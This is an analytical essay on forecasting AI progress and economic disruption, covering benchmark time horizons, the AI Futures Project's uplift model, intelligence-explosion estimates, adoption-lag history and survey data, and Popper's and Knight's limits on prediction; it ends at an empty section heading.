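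In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) challenges forecasts based on horizons by comparing the 80% horizons that forecasters infer from ECI scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Redwood Research had estimated the gap between METR's suite and randomly chosen tasks at AI companies at only a factor of 2 or 3. Part of the disagreement may arise because Naam used horizons inferred from ECI scores rather than horizons measured by METR.

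Even the larger gap would do limited damage to a forecast if it stayed constant. A factor of 33 is five doublings, so real work would lag behind the benchmark by about 18 months at the current pace. A widening gap would do much more damage, because progress at work would then follow a different trend from progress on benchmarks. Naam reports that the gap widened between June and October 2026, as OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolations. Four months is too short to establish a trend, but the gap is worth tracking.

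### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters that includes Kokotajlo, has built the most detailed public model of this kind. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. In July 2026, the group estimated in a preliminary analysis that actual progress was about 75% as fast as in the scenario (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*).

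The model's first milestone is the *Automated Coder*, an AI good enough at coding that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI can reach this milestone without the company dismissing anyone. The model estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires and when developers will have that much. Since August 2026, it has had three ways to estimate the requirement, called *anchors*: time horizon, coding uplift and company revenue.

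A forecaster using the time-horizon anchor has to decide how long a horizon is enough. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the four-month doubling time he was then using. His median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, so a sizeable part of the change came from his judgement about the horizon required.

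The forecaster also has to choose a curve. The group's earlier model, which accompanied *AI 2027*, gave substantial weight to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the next takes four and a half, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 50 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at that point.

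In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous physicist, published a long critique of that model. One of the main objections was that this curve gives an early date almost regardless of how capable AI is today. On this curve, an AI eight doublings short of the target reaches it in about 28 months, while an AI a thousand times less capable, eighteen doublings short, reaches it in about 42. With ordinary exponential growth, they would take 40 and 90 months. titotal also argued that the curve fitted METR's past measurements badly and that there was too little evidence for choosing it.

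Lifland replied that some of the criticisms were right and corrected the model, but he defended the idea of acceleration. An AI that can do everything people can do has no longest task, so at some point its horizon has to grow faster than any exponential. That is a good reason to expect acceleration eventually, but it can't be used to predict when the acceleration will start, and the forecast depended on it starting at once.

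By August 2026 the group had largely come to see horizons as a weak basis for predicting a date. Lifland and colleagues called the method's weaknesses "huge", because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and because people disagree strongly about the curve. Lifland added that the old model had given December 2028 for a similar milestone, while his own median was 2030 because he had pushed it back to allow for unknown errors. At that point he thought 2030 looked more accurate.

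The revenue anchor estimates capability from what customers pay. The leading developer's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points, so a forecaster can guess how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have and estimate the capability level from that. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much of its computing power a company uses to serve customers. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the group expected growth to slow, and its median estimate for current growth was five- to sevenfold a year.

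Kokotajlo found it striking that all three anchors gave him nearly the same date. This deserves less weight than agreement between three measurements would, because one person chose the inputs to all three by judgement and each anchor feeds into the same projection of effective compute. The group acknowledged that it might have subconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed its existing views. Halstead also discounted the model's output. With his inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he lowered to 60% and 80%.

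### The uplift calculation

The group gives most weight to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the useful quantity is uplift minus 1. If this grows exponentially, then

months to the milestone = doubling time × log₂[(target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028 counting from August 2026.

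The present uplift is uncertain, though. A METR study of developers gave figures between 1.04 and 1.2. If it is 1.2, uplift minus 1 is 0.2 and has to grow 95-fold, which takes about 33 months. If it is 1.04, uplift minus 1 has to grow 475-fold, which takes about 44 months, until spring 2030. The table shows the wait in months for several present uplifts and doubling times, with the target still at 20.

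| Present uplift | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 31 | 44 | 62 |
| 1.2 | 23 | 33 | 46 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 | 30 |
| 4 | 9 | 13 | 19 |

An error in the present uplift matters most when AI is helping only a little. The difference between 1.04 and 1.2 moves the date by almost a year, while the same difference of 0.16 between 2 and 2.16 moves it by about a month. Once AI clearly doubles programmers' speed, the exact figure matters little and the doubling time becomes the main source of error. The target uplift matters less than either. The full model implies an uplift of about 32 at the milestone in the median case, and using that instead of 20 would add less than four months.

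Both inputs that matter are hard to measure. In a randomised trial with early-2025 tools, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they used AI. Their uplift was below 1, a case the formula does not cover. The history of positive uplift may therefore be less than two years long, which is a short period for fitting an exponential. The history for time horizons is about seven years long.

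The later figures of 1.04 to 1.2 are probably too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. Surveys are likely to overstate the uplift. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 at first and of 4 after seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, which staff were using by then, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. If staff exaggerate by the same proportion every time, the growth rate is still informative, but they may have exaggerated more as better models made them more enthusiastic.

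"Speed-up" can also mean several things, including time saved and increased value. A programmer who uses AI to build a tool that nobody would otherwise have bothered to build saves a huge amount of time on it, but the tool may have little value. In a METR survey from early 2026, 349 technical workers estimated that the value of their work had changed by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, and METR gave reasons to doubt even that.

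In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot used only one task, and because it compared two AI models, it did not measure the uplift over working without AI. Repeating the experiment with each new model could show how fast uplift grows without relying on anyone's opinion of their own productivity.

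### AI research that speeds itself up

An Automated Coder would matter mainly because it could speed up AI research. Tom Davidson, who studies this effect, describes it as a feedback loop in *Updates from METR report* (2026). More capable AI supplies more research labour, which adds to the total research effort and so produces more capable AI. The loop accelerates only if the feedback around the whole loop is strong enough.

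Labour is the easiest part of research to increase, but research also needs experiments, and experiments need chips. Suppose programming takes half the time in a project and waiting for experiments takes the rest. Doubling the speed of programming would make the project a third faster, and even instant programming would only double its speed. Ideas also get harder to find. Davidson adds that some improvements may appear only in larger training runs, in which case no number of automated researchers could find them on existing computers.

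*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) turns part of this argument into a formal model. Earlier models generally treated research effort as one quantity, so enough weak researchers could replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that this would mean enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The new model therefore separates *capability*, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, the amount of research AI produces with a given amount of computing power.

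Neither capability nor efficiency can make up for a lack of the other. If AI can do only half the tasks, people have to do the rest, which limits total output. With the value Tadepalli uses for how easily one task can substitute for another, even unlimited computing power would multiply research output by at most about six. If AI can do 90% of tasks, the limit rises to about 370 times. But if AI is so inefficient that the available chips can supply only as much research labour as the human staff, total output can at most double, even if AI can do nearly every task.

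For each of the two, Tadepalli asks how many doublings result from doubling the total research done so far. If both answers are above 1, each round of progress adds more than enough research capacity to produce the next, and AI progress keeps accelerating with no extra chips or people, which is called a *software intelligence explosion*. If either is below 1, progress slows down.

Using METR's horizons among other data, Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Efficiency is therefore the likely obstacle, and its estimate is almost exactly at the dividing line. An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations overall, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so better data on this rate would improve the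 forecast more than better data on everything else in the model combined.

Even at 1.07, the explosion would start slowly. In the model's long run, doubling the total research done so far would raise the growth rate of AI technology by only about 5%. The model also leaves out the chips needed for experiments and for training new AI systems, so 49% is probably too high if chips are the real constraint.

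METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, is the most direct evidence so far on whether the loop has started. METR had unusual access to Anthropic's research and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck ahead. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

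Davidson concluded that AI would automate AI research much sooner than he had thought. He changed his view less on whether an intelligence explosion would follow. He argued that a doubling in the speed of progress rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power holds research back, but that the shortage could still slow research later. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That result depends heavily on the assumption of compounding, since researchers have so far seen the speed of progress double only once.

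The AI Futures Project changed its forecast within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translated METR's estimate into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance by November. They now expect a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, an AI that a company would give up all its human researchers to keep, in 2027. Until then, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this only a 50% chance before 2029. The new date also makes the old model's date of December 2028 for automated coding look too late, though in August Lifland had called it too early.

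A miss this large after three months suggests that the August range was too narrow, though events to which a model gives a 4% chance do happen. The group accepts that its model went wrong but has not settled where. Its replacement methods also do not agree closely. When the group keeps only the simulations that match a speed-up of 1.7 times, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. Extrapolating from staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. A company planning its safety work or a government drafting a law would need to know which date to expect, even though both are near.

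### From a coding milestone to a date for disruption

The AI Futures Project says its forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Before August 2026, it had not been clear about whether it was predicting what would actually happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. To estimate what will actually happen, a reader has to factor in the chance of a slowdown. For example, Halstead's August forecast gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. If there is a one in four chance that regulation, an agreement between companies or a war delays it beyond that date, the figure falls to 45%. The group is campaigning for such a delay, and in a November post it called for the whole industry to pause.

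An Automated Coder is also very different from disruption as most people would experience it. The definition concerns the preferences of one company, which gets the newest model first, employs people who know its faults, and produces software that computers can often test. A hospital or an insurance office has none of these advantages. The group's November forecast includes a broader milestone, AI that can automate all white-collar work, with a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. But this milestone also describes what AI could do, and offices would still have to adopt the technology.

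Suppose the uplift calculation is exactly right and the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. Its main effects on employment would come in 2030 if they lag by two years, or in 2048 if they lag by twenty. The choice of lag therefore moves the date by 18 years, while varying present uplift across its whole range, from 1.04 to 2, moves it by less than two years.

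## The view that adoption sets a slow pace

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the lag to last decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They divide the route from a new method to its effects on society into four stages, each with its own speed limit:

1. *Invention*: researchers develop a new method, such as the large language model.
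2. *Innovation*: companies turn the method into products, such as a code editor with AI built in.
3. *Adoption*: a person, team or firm decides to use the product and learns how.
4. *Diffusion*: organisations change how they work, and governments and professions change laws and norms, so that the product can be useful on a large scale.

A model can do very well at the first stage and still be of limited use to a law firm. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the bar exam, but the exam rewards memorised knowledge, which language models retrieve well, and its questions differ from lawyers' daily work. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same gap between benchmark scores and usefulness at work in other professions.

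Developers also use what they learn in the later stages to improve the earlier ones. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, contrasts self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that needed only three hours of games against itself to play chess better than any human. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to try each version on real roads.

AI adoption is slowest where mistakes can kill people. Epic, a medical software company, made a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A hospital with this experience has good reason to test the next tool for a long time, however capable its model. Narayanan and Kapoor think the use of AI in such fields trails innovation by decades.

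Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the limits on AI's impact lie outside the AI system, so news about capability should barely change their forecast. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they told readers not to treat the disappointing launch of GPT-5 as evidence for their view, or the next breakthrough as evidence against it. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of failing to modernise it, and a more capable model would not remove the institutional obstacles.

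### What Narayanan and Kapoor now claim

Narayanan and Kapoor are confident only about timing, and only in broad terms. They wrote in 2025 that the social effects of AI three to five years ahead were "anyone's guess", even considering only the spread of existing capabilities. AI companions and the delusions some users developed with chatbots had surprised most observers, while the election manipulation many people predicted had not appeared. When the *AI 2027* forecasters asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would look much like 2025, but they declined to describe 2035 or 2045.

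The forecast of "decades" is a median outcome with no probabilities attached, so it will be hard to score before the 2040s. But it implies that people will be slow to use AI intensively, and researchers can check that now with surveys.

Their position on AI that improves itself has shifted. In September 2025 they wrote that their thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself, but conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. By July 2026 the main claim included this condition. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, said the framework was correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement broke with the past. Narayanan still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everybody out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant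 in responses to AI*, announced a new research organisation, and the first item on its agenda is how to measure progress towards self-improvement. They still think that human and organisational change limits the pace more than capability does.

The revised view is easier to defend, but it depends more on capability forecasts, which it was supposed to make less important. METR's estimate that research at Anthropic has doubled in speed should now worry anyone who holds the view. There is also some evidence on the other side. In tests by Kapoor and colleagues, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. Both findings could be right, because AI may speed up research a great deal by doing the parts that are easy to check while people still choose the questions.

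Predicting a long lag is also in tension with trying to shorten it. In medicine, Kapoor and colleagues agree that clinical trials may hold back new drugs more than a shortage of good candidates does, and they ask how regulators could speed up testing. If reformers succeed, the lag in that field will shrink, which is one more reason not to assume that future lags will match past ones.

### Electric motors, adoption lags and the J-curve

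The classic historical study is *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) by the economist Paul David. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned overhead shafts, and belts and pulleys carried the power to machines packed closely together. *On the Dynamo and Email* recounts that owners who bought electric motors at first often replaced only the steam engine. Putting a small motor on each machine worked better because managers could then place machines in the order of the work. But that meant redesigning the factory, and few owners wanted to scrap a building that still made money.

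In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share did not reach half until about forty years after the stations opened. Productivity growth in manufacturing rose by around five percentage points in the 1920s, and the economist Paul David linked the rise to the installation of motors on individual machines.

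Electricity is only one case, and writers tend to pick it because its adoption was slow. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. That average is a poor forecast for AI in rich countries, because it includes poor countries that waited a long time and because newer technologies arrived faster than older ones. It also measures when a technology first reaches a country. Generative AI has already reached almost everywhere that people have internet access, but how long intensive use will take is still unknown.

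When firms redesign their work to use a new technology, measured productivity can fall before it rises, a pattern economists call the *productivity J-curve*. Suppose a firm's 100 employees make 100 units a day, and the firm assigns ten of them to redesign its work. Output drops to 90, so measured productivity falls by 10%, because statisticians count the ten salaries as a cost but do not count better procedures as output. Two years later the ten return to their old jobs and the firm makes 120 units a day. On a chart, the dip and the larger rise look roughly like a J.

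Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*, reports that Elsie Peng of Goldman Sachs tried to estimate the timing of this curve for computing. Productivity suffered slightly for the first four years, and the gains became statistically significant only after eight. They peaked in year twelve, at about 0.6 percentage points. For every dollar firms spent on hardware, they had to spend at least $1.70 on software, data systems and reorganisation.

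If the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 corresponds to that of the personal computer in 1981, the gains from AI would begin around 2030 and peak around 2034, much sooner than "decades" suggests. But these dates depend on the choice of starting year, and agents that can work through long tasks came after 2022. Starting from 2025 would put the peak in 2037. Peng also found that firms are buying AI hardware faster than they bought computing equipment at the same stage, but seem to be reorganising more slowly.

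### The case for faster adoption

Other analysts expect the change to take years rather than decades. *Beyond the AI Hype*, from the European think tank CFG, gives autonomous agents and automated research as the main reasons.

The simplest evidence that AI is being adopted quickly is the number of users. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* reports, from a series of national surveys, that generative AI reached about 44% of American workers in a third of the time that personal computers took. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this comparison ignores how much people use each technology and what it costs to start. A computer was a major purchase in the 1980s, whereas anyone can try a chatbot for free. They also discount ChatGPT's rapid growth in its first two months, because a year later the number of users had apparently only doubled.

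Narayanan and Kapoor want to know how long people use AI and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI first released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. But with GPT-5, OpenAI made ChatGPT pick the reasoning model automatically, so users did not have to learn anything, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that use rose dramatically. This is awkward for the view that adoption is slow, because it shows that some barriers to adoption are design faults that a supplier can fix in one update.

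AI may be able to do its own integration. People had to redesign factories to make use of the electric motor. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that AI might adapt itself to a job, whereas earlier technologies required employers to adapt the job. An agent that can read a firm's files, connect its old databases and learn from corrections could do part of the work behind that $1.70. It would still lack whatever employees know but have never written down, and it could not give itself the legal authority to approve an audit.

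theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the whole dispute comes down to whether AI will be able to do everything a person can, including manage other AIs. If it will, human supervision is not a lasting bottleneck. That is a strong argument about the end point. It says much less about the date, because a bank could take fifteen years to trust an AI manager that was good enough on the first day.

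Competition may shorten those fifteen years. New companies have no old procedures to replace, and some will ignore rules that established firms follow, as Uber did with taxi laws. Competitive pressure is intense in translation, where customers can switch to a cheaper translator in an afternoon, and weaker in medicine, where they can't easily switch to an unlicensed hospital. If competition drives adoption, disruption should reach lightly regulated work with easily judged results well before it reaches medicine or the courts. Faster work is also not always more useful. In legal services, for example, Narayanan and Kapoor think much of the gain goes into an arms race between rivals.

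Some critics of the label "normal technology" accept much of the predicted timing. *AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But it argues that AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did, even if the change comes slowly.

### How much people used AI in 2026

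In August 2026, according to the Harvard tracker, 60.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, and 40.5% of workers used it for their jobs. Yet workers used it in only 5.3% of all working hours, and the time it saved them equaled 2.1% of all working hours. In August 2024, about 40% of the same age group used generative AI, and workers used it in between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

The growth has not been smooth. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, gives the tracker's May results as 45.2% of workers and 6.3% of hours, and both had fallen by August. A single unusual survey could explain the fall, but the August share of workers was no higher than the 40.7% of the previous November.

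US Census Bureau survey data show steadier growth. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by Kent Applied, a consultancy that sells AI services, reports that 17.3% of American businesses used AI in November 2025 and 24.6% did by early October 2026. The share is higher among firms with at least 250 employees. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated from the same survey that it rose from about 30% in February to 40.7% in October.

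Longer comparisons are difficult because the Census Bureau keeps changing the question. Until November 2025, it asked whether a business used AI to produce goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share of businesses answering yes to that question rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The bureau then asked about AI in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%. In October 2026, following an executive order, it began asking businesses whether they used "Super Intelligence".

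*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". Workers use generative AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of those occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use it. Since people doing very similar work make different choices about using it, a lack of capability can't be the only thing holding use back.

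The benefits are even more concentrated. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of 38,375 American adults from the summer of 2026. In it, 55% of workers did not use AI for work even once a month. The 9% of workers who said AI saved them eight hours a week or more accounted, by their own estimate, for over half of all the hours saved.

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Although 69% of the firms used AI, the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

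These results support Narayanan and Kapoor on the depth of use, but two years of surveys can't show whether use will stay shallow for long. Hours of use will also become a less reliable measure as agents improve. An agent that works overnight adds nothing to the hours its user spends using AI, so a survey could miss much of the change it was meant to detect.

### Disruption from systems that already exist

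If most people make little use of today's systems, wider use could cause a lot of change even if developers never released a better one. Some people conclude that much disruption is already bound to happen.

Verschuere and Cameron, who work for the trading firm Liminal Capital, have built an economic model based on this view. They argue that employers have given workers AI tools much faster than they have redesigned work around them, so most of the gains are still to come. In their model, each industry approaches a ceiling set by the share of its work that AI can complete from start to finish, which is about 12% in construction and 75% in customer service. They assume that better models will not raise these ceilings, which is doubtful as a forecast but suitable for estimating what today's systems could do. They disclose that they could profit if AI investments rise in value.

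A simple calculation shows how the timing works. Suppose AI stops improving at the end of 2026, when people use it in 5% of working hours. Suppose also that today's systems would be worth using in 40% of hours once firms had reorganised around them. An S-shaped *logistic curve* describes the spread if

yearly growth in use = *r* × *a* × (1 − *a*/*K*),

where *a* is the current share of hours, *K* is the ceiling of 40%, and *r* is the adoption rate. Use grows slowly at first because few people have experience to pass on, and slowly at the end because few suitable uses remain. It grows fastest at half the ceiling, here 20% of hours, and

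years until the steepest change = ln(*K*/*a*₀ − 1)/*r*,

where *a*₀ is the starting share. With these numbers, *K*/*a*₀ − 1 is 7, and its natural logarithm is about 1.95.

If nearly every business will eventually use AI, the Census figures on businesses imply a rate *r* of roughly 0.5 per year under both the old wording and the new. Electric motors took a little over twenty years to go from just under 5% of factory power to half, which implies an *r* of about 0.14. The table gives the share of working hours at each of these rates and at half the Census rate.

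| End of year | *r* = 0.5 (businesses starting to use AI) | *r* = 0.25 (half that rate) | *r* = 0.14 (electric motors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 11% | 8% | 6% |
| 2030 | 21% | 11% | 8% |
| 2034 | 35% | 21% | 12% |
| 2038 | 39% | 30% | 17% |
| 2042 | 40% | 35% | 23% |
| Steepest change | late 2030 | autumn 2034 | late 2040 |

Whatever the rate, 35 of the 40 percentage points come after AI stops improving. Halving the rate from 0.5 to 0.25 doubles the time until use grows fastest, from about four years to eight, and halves that peak growth from 5 points a year to 2.5.

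The ceiling has less effect on the date of the steepest change. At a rate of 0.5, a ceiling of 20% would bring that date forward to early 2029, and a ceiling of 60% would delay it to autumn 2031. But the ceiling determines the total amount of change, and it is very hard to estimate from early data because curves with ceilings of 20% and 60% look much alike at the start.

The electric-motor column is close to the pace Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. At that rate, use takes 31 years to rise from a tenth to nine-tenths of its ceiling, compared with nine years at a rate of 0.5. The survey figures for working hours in August 2024 and August 2026 imply a rate between 0.23 and 1.25, if the ceiling is 40%. Even the lowest rate in that range is faster than the rate for electric motors. That range deserves some scepticism, because the first users are the easiest to win over and most firms have not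 yet attempted the kind of reorganisation that delayed factory owners.

The example assumes a constant rate and a fixed ceiling, and it ignores price changes and people who stop using AI. If developers keep improving AI, the ceiling will rise while people are still adopting the earlier systems. The total change would then be larger, and there might be no single steepest year.

The curve also describes use of AI rather than disruption. In the Harvard data, each hour of use is associated with about 0.4 hours saved. If that ratio held when AI was used for 40% of working hours, it would save 16% of all working time, though later users may well gain less than early enthusiasts. Employers could use the saved time to increase output, shorten the working week or reduce staff. So far, they have rarely changed staff numbers. In the Census survey that Tabarrok cites, from the winter of 2025–26, 95.7%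 of businesses reported that AI had no effect on their total employment in the previous six months.

"Committed" is therefore too strong a word. Climate scientists use it for warming that past emissions will cause even if all emissions stop. Unused AI systems, by contrast, have no effect until somebody decides to use them, and a licensing board, a court or a union contract can discourage that. Change is most likely where using AI is already worthwhile and legal, as it is for many of the people who save a day a week. If AI development halted, those workers' colleagues could still catch up with them by using existing systems, so a government that secured a halt would still need a plan for office work.

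## The view that neither date nor form can be forecast with confidence

The adoption table was easy to calculate because it was based on the assumption that AI would stop improving at the end of 2026. Without that assumption, a forecaster also has to predict what researchers will discover and how people will respond. Anyone who doubts that these can be predicted can accept parts of the other three views and still think that no forecast deserves much confidence.

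### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper thought he had proved that nobody can predict the course of history. His target was *historicism*, his name for theories, such as Marx's, that claim to foresee history by finding its laws or patterns. He summarised the proof in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), and McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, goes through the steps:

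1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore, there can be no science of history that works like theoretical physics, and historicism fails.

McDonough cites Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because the population was growing and resources were limited. Malthus could not have known what later generations would learn about growing food and limiting births.

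The argument depends mainly on step 2. Popper defended it by arguing that people can't know today what they will only find out tomorrow. If somebody in 1957 had fully understood how the internet would work, the internet would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. He also claimed to have formally proved that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results, roughly because it would have to do its future reasoning in advance.

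Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that step 2 is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever nobody knows yet, then nobody knows it now, but this doesn't show that any such knowledge will turn up. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells students that they will miss some exam questions because they can't know the answers they don't know. It still considers it likely that unforeseen discoveries will change history, but because of past experience, not logic.

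Other critics point out that people foresaw television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build it. This objection matters more for AI, because a forecaster can predict that next year's systems will complete longer tasks without knowing what algorithm they will use.

Popper would have answered that such a forecast relies on a trend, not a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that a law holds everywhere, while a trend describes one period and can reverse when the conditions behind it change. For example, some of the recent growth in METR's time horizon may have come from an expansion of reinforcement learning that developers cannot repeat.

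Popper allowed conditional predictions, and he thought most predictions in natural science were of this kind. Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally only because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, and society is neither. On this view, a forecaster may predict how AI will improve if computing power keeps growing at a given rate and the link between computing power and AI improvement holds, but has no scientific basis for making that prediction unconditionally.

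In a passage that Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes, Popper also says that the argument rules out prediction only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences events. The argument therefore counts most against forecasts of when AI will be able to do original research, and less against forecasts of how fast firms will adopt software they can already buy. If AI takes over much of research and knowledge grows faster, the argument will apply to more of the future. But even if every step is sound, it rules out only scientific prediction of the whole course of history, and giving an event a 70% chance can still be a better forecast than giving it a 10% chance.

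### Knight on risk and uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight asked where such probabilities could come from. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, proposed the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and kept "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. He had distinguished three sorts of probability:

- *A priori probability*, which a person can calculate from the set-up, as with a fair die.
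- *Statistical probability*, which a person finds by counting similar cases, as a fire insurer does with buildings.
- *Estimates*, which a person has to make when there are too few similar cases to count.

Knight's example of an estimate is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer can work out many of the costs, but the decision is so unusual that nobody can calculate the chance that the judgement is wrong. Someone forecasting disruption from AI is in a worse position, because the manufacturer can at least look at how other factories were enlarged.

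Probabilities can still apply to unique events. Knight stressed that business people judge the odds in such cases and also judge how far to trust their own estimate, which affects what they do just as much. He thought insurance and pure judgement differed only in degree, since no two insured buildings are exactly alike and even the most unusual event resembles some others. People can always find a class of similar cases if they define similarity loosely enough.

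The difficulty in forecasting AI's effects from past cases is choosing which cases to compare it with. A forecaster who compares AI with electric motors will expect the main productivity gains after several decades, while one who compares it with the personal computer will expect them to peak after about twelve years. A forecaster who thinks of AI as a new kind of worker has no earlier case to use. Forecasters can leave less to judgement alone by separating out the parts of the question that do have past cases to count, such as how long large firms take to replace their accounting systems or how often professional bodies have kept out a cheaper competitor.

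### The missing track record

In practice, forecasting AGI is close to Knight's third kind. Nobody has a record of predicting its arrival, and skill on short, precise questions may not carry over to it. Sarma and colleagues add that there is no evidence about whether to give more weight to AI researchers, who know the technology, or to superforecasters, who know how to forecast.

The models have had little independent testing. In climate science, rival groups build competing models and check each other's. According to Sarma and colleagues, nobody has systematically tried to reproduce the influential AI forecasting models, look for coding errors or run them on different assumptions. Some of these models depend on estimates of the human brain's computing capacity, which differ by orders of magnitude, so a forecaster's starting beliefs can largely determine the answer. Outside criticism can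 help, as when titotal's critique led the AI Futures Project to correct its earlier model, but one critic can't replace routine checking by many researchers.

Sarma and colleagues do find some signals robust, giving their highest rating to capital investment, growth in computing power and the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates. They give their lowest to specific dates and forecasts of economic impact. The ratings describe how consistent and independent the signals are, not how well they have predicted anything. The high rating for the movement of forecasts seems generous, since Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

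They also suggest that the field may be in what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic state, in which people do not agree on what counts as evidence. If so, more data might not resolve any of the disputes. That looks too pessimistic for at least some of them. Davidson and the AI Futures Project both brought their forecasts forward because of METR's estimate that research at Anthropic had doubled in speed, so both apparently counted the estimate as evidence.

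### Forecasts scored after 25 years

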